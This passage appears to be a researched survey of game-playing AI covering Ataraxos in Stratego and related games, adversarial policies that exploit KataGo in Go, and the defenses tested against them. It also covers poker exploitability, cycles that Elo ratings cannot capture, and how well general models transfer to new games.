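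A long match matters more in Stratego than in chess because strong players have to vary their play at random, which lets weaker players win more often. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, told the developers that margins between top players are very thin because nobody can avoid taking risks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, for an effective win rate of 85%, or a lead of about 300 points by the Elo formula. Niemeijer earned $1,300 out of a possible $3,000.

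Leaving out the draws, an equally strong player would win at least 15 of 16 games only 0.026% of the time. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer was learning. But even if they provided only half as much information as independent games, the result would be equivalent to a score of 7–1 or 8–0, which an equal player would match or beat 3.5% or 0.4% of the time, respectively. Niemeijer's freedom to adapt should have helped him, so the score may understate how much stronger the program was.

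Players noticed that Ataraxos played differently from top humans. It put strong pieces near the front more often and left its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It avoided some common bluffs and tried others that people thought far too risky. When it was losing, it stalled and harassed its opponent, which some players found rude. It was also more willing to accept an early draw if attacking looked unfavorable, as it did in the eleventh game against Niemeijer.

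One opponent cannot represent every style of play, which was also a problem with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. The developers therefore took Ataraxos to the world championship in August 2025, where attendees played against it. It won 38 games and lost two. If those attendees were as strong as the people who played DeepNash in 2023, luck would produce such a large difference between the two programs' results only about 0.4% of the time. The programs cannot be compared directly, because when Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

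DeepNash's third place on Gravon showed that it was better than most people on a small list, but not how many stronger players there were elsewhere. Ataraxos beat Niemeijer, who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks, so anyone better than Ataraxos would have to be stronger than Niemeijer but absent from the top of the rankings, or have a style that the program happened to handle badly. The 40 championship games also make such a player unlikely, though it is unclear how many of the leading players took part.

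Stratego therefore moved from high-human to super-human in 2025. The encyclopedia's editors still list it as high-human, dated 2022, which is right for DeepNash but out of date for the game. The first version of the Ataraxos paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025), called the program's level "vastly superhuman". The current version, published in *Nature* in autumn 2026, claims only the first superhuman result in the game's history. The more modest wording fits better, because 20 games are too few to show how far ahead the program is.

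### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The developers used the same methods for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, each player has only eight pieces, so games are shorter and depend more on bluffing and luck. Ataraxos played 200 games against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. The belief network was not ready at first, so Ataraxos played the first three series without search.

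| Opponent | Search | Wins–losses–draws | Chance that an equal player does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | No | 29–17–4 | 5% |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | No | 36–12–2 | 0.04% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | No | 26–21–3 | 28% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Yes | 31–14–5 | 0.8% |

Without search, Ataraxos may have been no better than Niemeijer, but 50 games were too few to tell. With search, it did clearly better, even though Niemeijer had already seen 50 of its setups. This is good evidence that Ataraxos with search is super-human, although the second-ranked player did not take part.

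There is no comparable evidence from human players for Hanabi or *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game. In Hanabi, players cooperate to score up to 25 points. Teams of Ataraxos copies averaged 24.4 to 24.9, depending on the number of players, and got a perfect score in 58% of five-player games and 90% of three-player games. These are the best results by any program, but they measure how well Ataraxos plays with itself, and a person might not understand its hints.

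In *dou dizhu*, one player, the landlord, tries to get rid of all their cards before either of two cooperating opponents does. The developers tested Ataraxos against PerfectDou, the best earlier program, on 10,000 deals. The programs played each deal twice, swapping sides, which reduces the effect of luck as mirrored hands do in poker. Ataraxos won by an average of 0.199 points a deal, about 13 times the uncertainty. This put it well ahead of PerfectDou, but the test did not measure it against human players.

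## Weaknesses that a rating does not show

Ataraxos, KataGo and the other superhuman programs were given that label after beating strong people who mostly played as they would against each other. The Elo formula predicts that a program rated far above every human will beat any human almost every time. KataGo, the free Go program that Shin Jin-seo played in 2026, gets stronger with more search before each move, measured in *visits*. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts KataGo's rating at 512 visits at about 4500, on a scale where the best human had 3845. With that gap, the formula predicts that the best human would win about two games in 100 and an amateur practically none.

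The researchers reached this figure by adding up rating gaps between programs. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and assumed that it would win at least 90% of its games against the best human. Shin's win with two extra stones suggests that this method exaggerates the programs' lead over humans.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

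Wang and colleagues then trained a program that beat KataGo in nearly every game but lost to a novice. A self-play program learns from both sides' moves, but this one, which they call an *adversary*, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. It had no access to the internals of KataGo's network, but it could query the network for its preferred move in any position, and it used the answers when looking ahead.

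The adversary began by playing at random and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough, and later gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that contains enemy stones, even doomed ones. KataGo passed in positions it judged to be won, the adversary passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost on points. This trick depends on the scoring rules, so it is weak evidence that KataGo misjudges the game itself. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost the next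 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found a weakness unrelated to scoring. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary sets up a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

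| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million visits a move, which take over an hour on a fast home computer. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion. It chose a losing move in all five. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,220 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

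Based only on the 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, the Elo formula would rate the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. But Tony Wang, a novice Go player, beat the adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted Wang's moves as if they were KataGo's. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have let it win, because it does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

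### People who copied the trick

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, is an American amateur one level below the top amateur rank, according to the Financial Times. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. A player of equal strength would do that well about once in 2,000 attempts. The attack also worked in the remaining game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

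Pelrine won even after giving the program nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Shin, by contrast, received two stones. An amateur who knows the right trick can therefore do far better against such a program than the world's best player can by playing well.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and other people have used the same idea against ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a live broadcast that people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb". 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his claim that knowing the trick in 2017 would have been enough to beat AlphaGo. This is a guess, but it is plausible because another team trained an opponent against a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Wang and colleagues report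 that this opponent won 65% of its games when the replica used 800 visits.

Self-play is bad at finding such weaknesses because both copies have them. If neither copy sees that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, and its owner goes on to win. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found the same problem in Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for a computer to work out the correct result of a position. Programs trained by AlphaZero's method sometimes won from theoretically lost positions because the other copy missed the win. A high win rate in self-play therefore does not prove that a program judges positions correctly.

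### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a new KataGo using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about half as long again, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and also tested two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that building up from small neighborhoods might cause the blindness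 to large rings.

| Defended program | Search per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 visits | 81% |
| The same program, with a different attacker | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 visits | 78% |

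The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project. The one that won 81% against the nine-round program won 4% at 4,096 visits. But some new attacker still won often against each defended program, usually with a small fraction of that program's training.

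Most of these attacks were variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu stressed that the attack on the transformer was still a ring attack. The exception, which produced the 91% in the table, tricks KataGo into giving away two stones and then uses the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. *Adversarial policies in Go* records that Pelrine reproduced that one by hand too. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain the ring attack to a novice, whereas KataGo did not learn the general idea from thousands of examples. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so they recommend research into faster ways of finding attacks.

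By August 2026 KataGo had its own transformer networks, which *Transformers are here*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes as much stronger. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone removed the weakness. Ke Jie's remark that month suggests that the weakness remained, though recorded games would be better evidence.

### A simple opponent for poker programs

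Exploitability, the average loss to a perfectly prepared opponent, measures this kind of weakness directly, but no-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to calculate it. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) found a way to calculate a lower bound on it using little computation. Their method, *local best response*, plays against a program whose strategy it can look up. After each of the program's moves, it updates the probability of every hand the program might hold.

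Suppose that the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and that it bets 80% of the time with the strong one and 40% with the weak one. After a bet, the strong hand is twice as likely as the weak one, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Say the pot is now 150 chips, calling costs 50, and the method's own hand beats only the weak one. Then

value of calling = 1/3 × 150 − 2/3 × 50 ≈ 17 chips

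Folding is worth 0, so calling is the better choice. The method also values each possible bet in the same way, allowing for the chance that the program folds, and picks the best option. It crudely assumes that nobody will bet again, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much. The method's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The method won 4,020 mbb/hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, the programs that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand. In the competition, the top three programs had beaten one another by less than 24 mbb/hand, and Slumbot had beaten Act1 although it was easier to exploit. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

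These programs all treated similar hands as identical, and much of their loss came from this. A program that kept all hands separate but considered only a few bet sizes did much better when the method kept to those sizes, winning 536 mbb/hand from it, but lost 2,403 when the method also used others. Libratus dealt with both problems in 2017 by re-solving during play, so the 2016 programs' results do not show that it was equally vulnerable.

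### Cycles, and why Elo cannot show them

KataGo beats professionals, people beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single ranking can match all three results. Suppose that A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If all three start at 1500 and *K* = 20, A gains an average of 20 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 4 points per game against B and loses an average of 4 per game against C. The same is true of B and C against their opponents, so all three ratings stay around 1500. The Elo formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, although one player in each pairing wins 70% of the games.

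The ratings also depend on which other players are in the pool. If someone enters an exact copy of B and everyone plays everyone equally often, A then has two opponents it usually beats and C has two it usually loses to. The best-fitting ratings put A about 35 points above B and 70 above C. The formula now gives A a 60% chance against C, although A still wins only 30% of those games.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found a real cycle among two versions of AlphaGo and the older program Zen. They proposed *multidimensional Elo*, which gives each player, in addition to a rating *r*, two numbers *x* and *y* that describe style:

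advantage of *i* over *j* = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>) + (*x*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>)

An advantage of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Let A, B and C have equal ratings and the styles (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced points on a circle. A's advantage over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. B has the same advantage over C, and C over A, so each has a 70% win rate against the next. The table compares the two systems on the Go programs.

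| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. The new system gets all three right, but it fits more parameters to the same results, so some improvement was inevitable. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the new system can still be manipulated by adding copies of a player.

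Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, *Nash averaging*, removes the effect of copies. In an imaginary game, two people each secretly pick a program from the list, and the two programs play each other. An optimal strategy for A, B and C is to pick each a third of the time. If a copy of B joins, the two Bs share B's third and nothing else changes. Each program's score is its average result against this mixture. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari programs and games, the human tester tied with the best programs, so the researchers doubted that any program was yet better than human.

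A rating method can only summarize games already played, so neither repair would have revealed KataGo's weakness in 2021, when the adversary did not exist and nobody had tried its strategy.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that a game's strategies have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of about that strength. Cycles are therefore few among the weakest strategies, most numerous in the middle and few again near perfect play. They tested the idea on nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the strongest cycles at middling ratings.

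In this picture, cycles should be rare among the best players. Wang and colleagues think the results in Go contradict this, but the adversary is a poor player by ordinary standards, so its cycle links the strongest players to much weaker ones. Games among strong players could be almost free of cycles, as Czarnecki and colleagues suggest, and a strong player could still lose to a weak one that knows the right trick.

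### What a rating promises

A defender of ratings can answer that a rating predicts average results against the people who actually play, and that KataGo's still does this well. Straka and colleagues similarly define "superhuman" for their Generals.io program by its results on the ladder, and a hidden weakness would not make those results false. The attack on KataGo also took a fixed copy to practice against and months of computing. Go players had used KataGo as a partner and to analyze their games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had found the trick.

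This answer is right about ratings, but it does not show that a program rated above every human will beat every human. Finding the trick took a lot of resources, but Pelrine could copy it after some study of the adversary's games. A person who kept losing to the same trick would also learn to avoid it, whereas the programs Pelrine beat did not learn between games. Public access matters too, because KataGo's attackers could practice against it for as long as they liked, which nobody could do against AlphaStar.

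### Strong at one game

A program with no such weakness would still be good at only one game. Plaat records an old criticism that researchers had to develop a new program for each game, whereas people can apply their intelligence to any game. In *general game playing*, a field with competitions organized from Stanford University, a program receives the rules of a game and must play it without further help. AlphaZero is less general, because people had to design how its network represented each game's board and moves.

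Julian Togelius and colleagues argued in 2026 that skill in one game carries over poorly to another, or even to a changed version of the same game. The milestone programs had this weakness. OpenAI Five could not play heroes it had not trained with, and AlphaStar needed training on each new map. General-purpose models are a better test of the argument, because they can attempt games they were not trained to play.

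*Game-TARS* (2025) took a model trained on many games and tested it on browser games it had not seen. In most of them, the model came close to or beat the best score among at least four people new to the game. This is evidence of transfer, though only at the level of a good beginner.

*OmniGameArena* (2026) let four models write down what they had learned from playing a game, and then changed the game. In a game about completing orders as a team, the lessons helped every model in every version, even when the workbenches and items were moved. In another, floor tiles dropped away one at a time, and most models learned to find a safe tile and stay there. That failed when whole clusters of tiles dropped at once. Claude Opus 4.7's lessons tripled its score in the original game but lowered it in all three changed versions. GPT-5.5, which had learned to move briefly and then look again, gained less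 in the original but was the only model to improve in every version. How well a skill carried over depended on whether the model had learned a general habit or a shortcut that suited one set of rules.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a test in which, on 14 of 16 Atari games, specialist programs trained by an older learning method still beat general models that play from the screen. In another test, the best of 14 freely available models averaged 0.84 on a four-point scale of progress in thousands of small independent games.

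The survey also describes an experiment with Slay the Spire, a single-player card game. The strongest models did about as well as the average human player but fell behind experts in longer runs. When the researchers renamed every term in the game but kept the rules, the models did worse, so part of their skill came from what they already knew about the game. A newly invented game would remove that advantage, but it would also have no experts, ladder or ratings. Researchers would have to recruit beginners for comparison, as they did for Game-TARS, and could show only whether a model learns the game faster or slower than those beginners.
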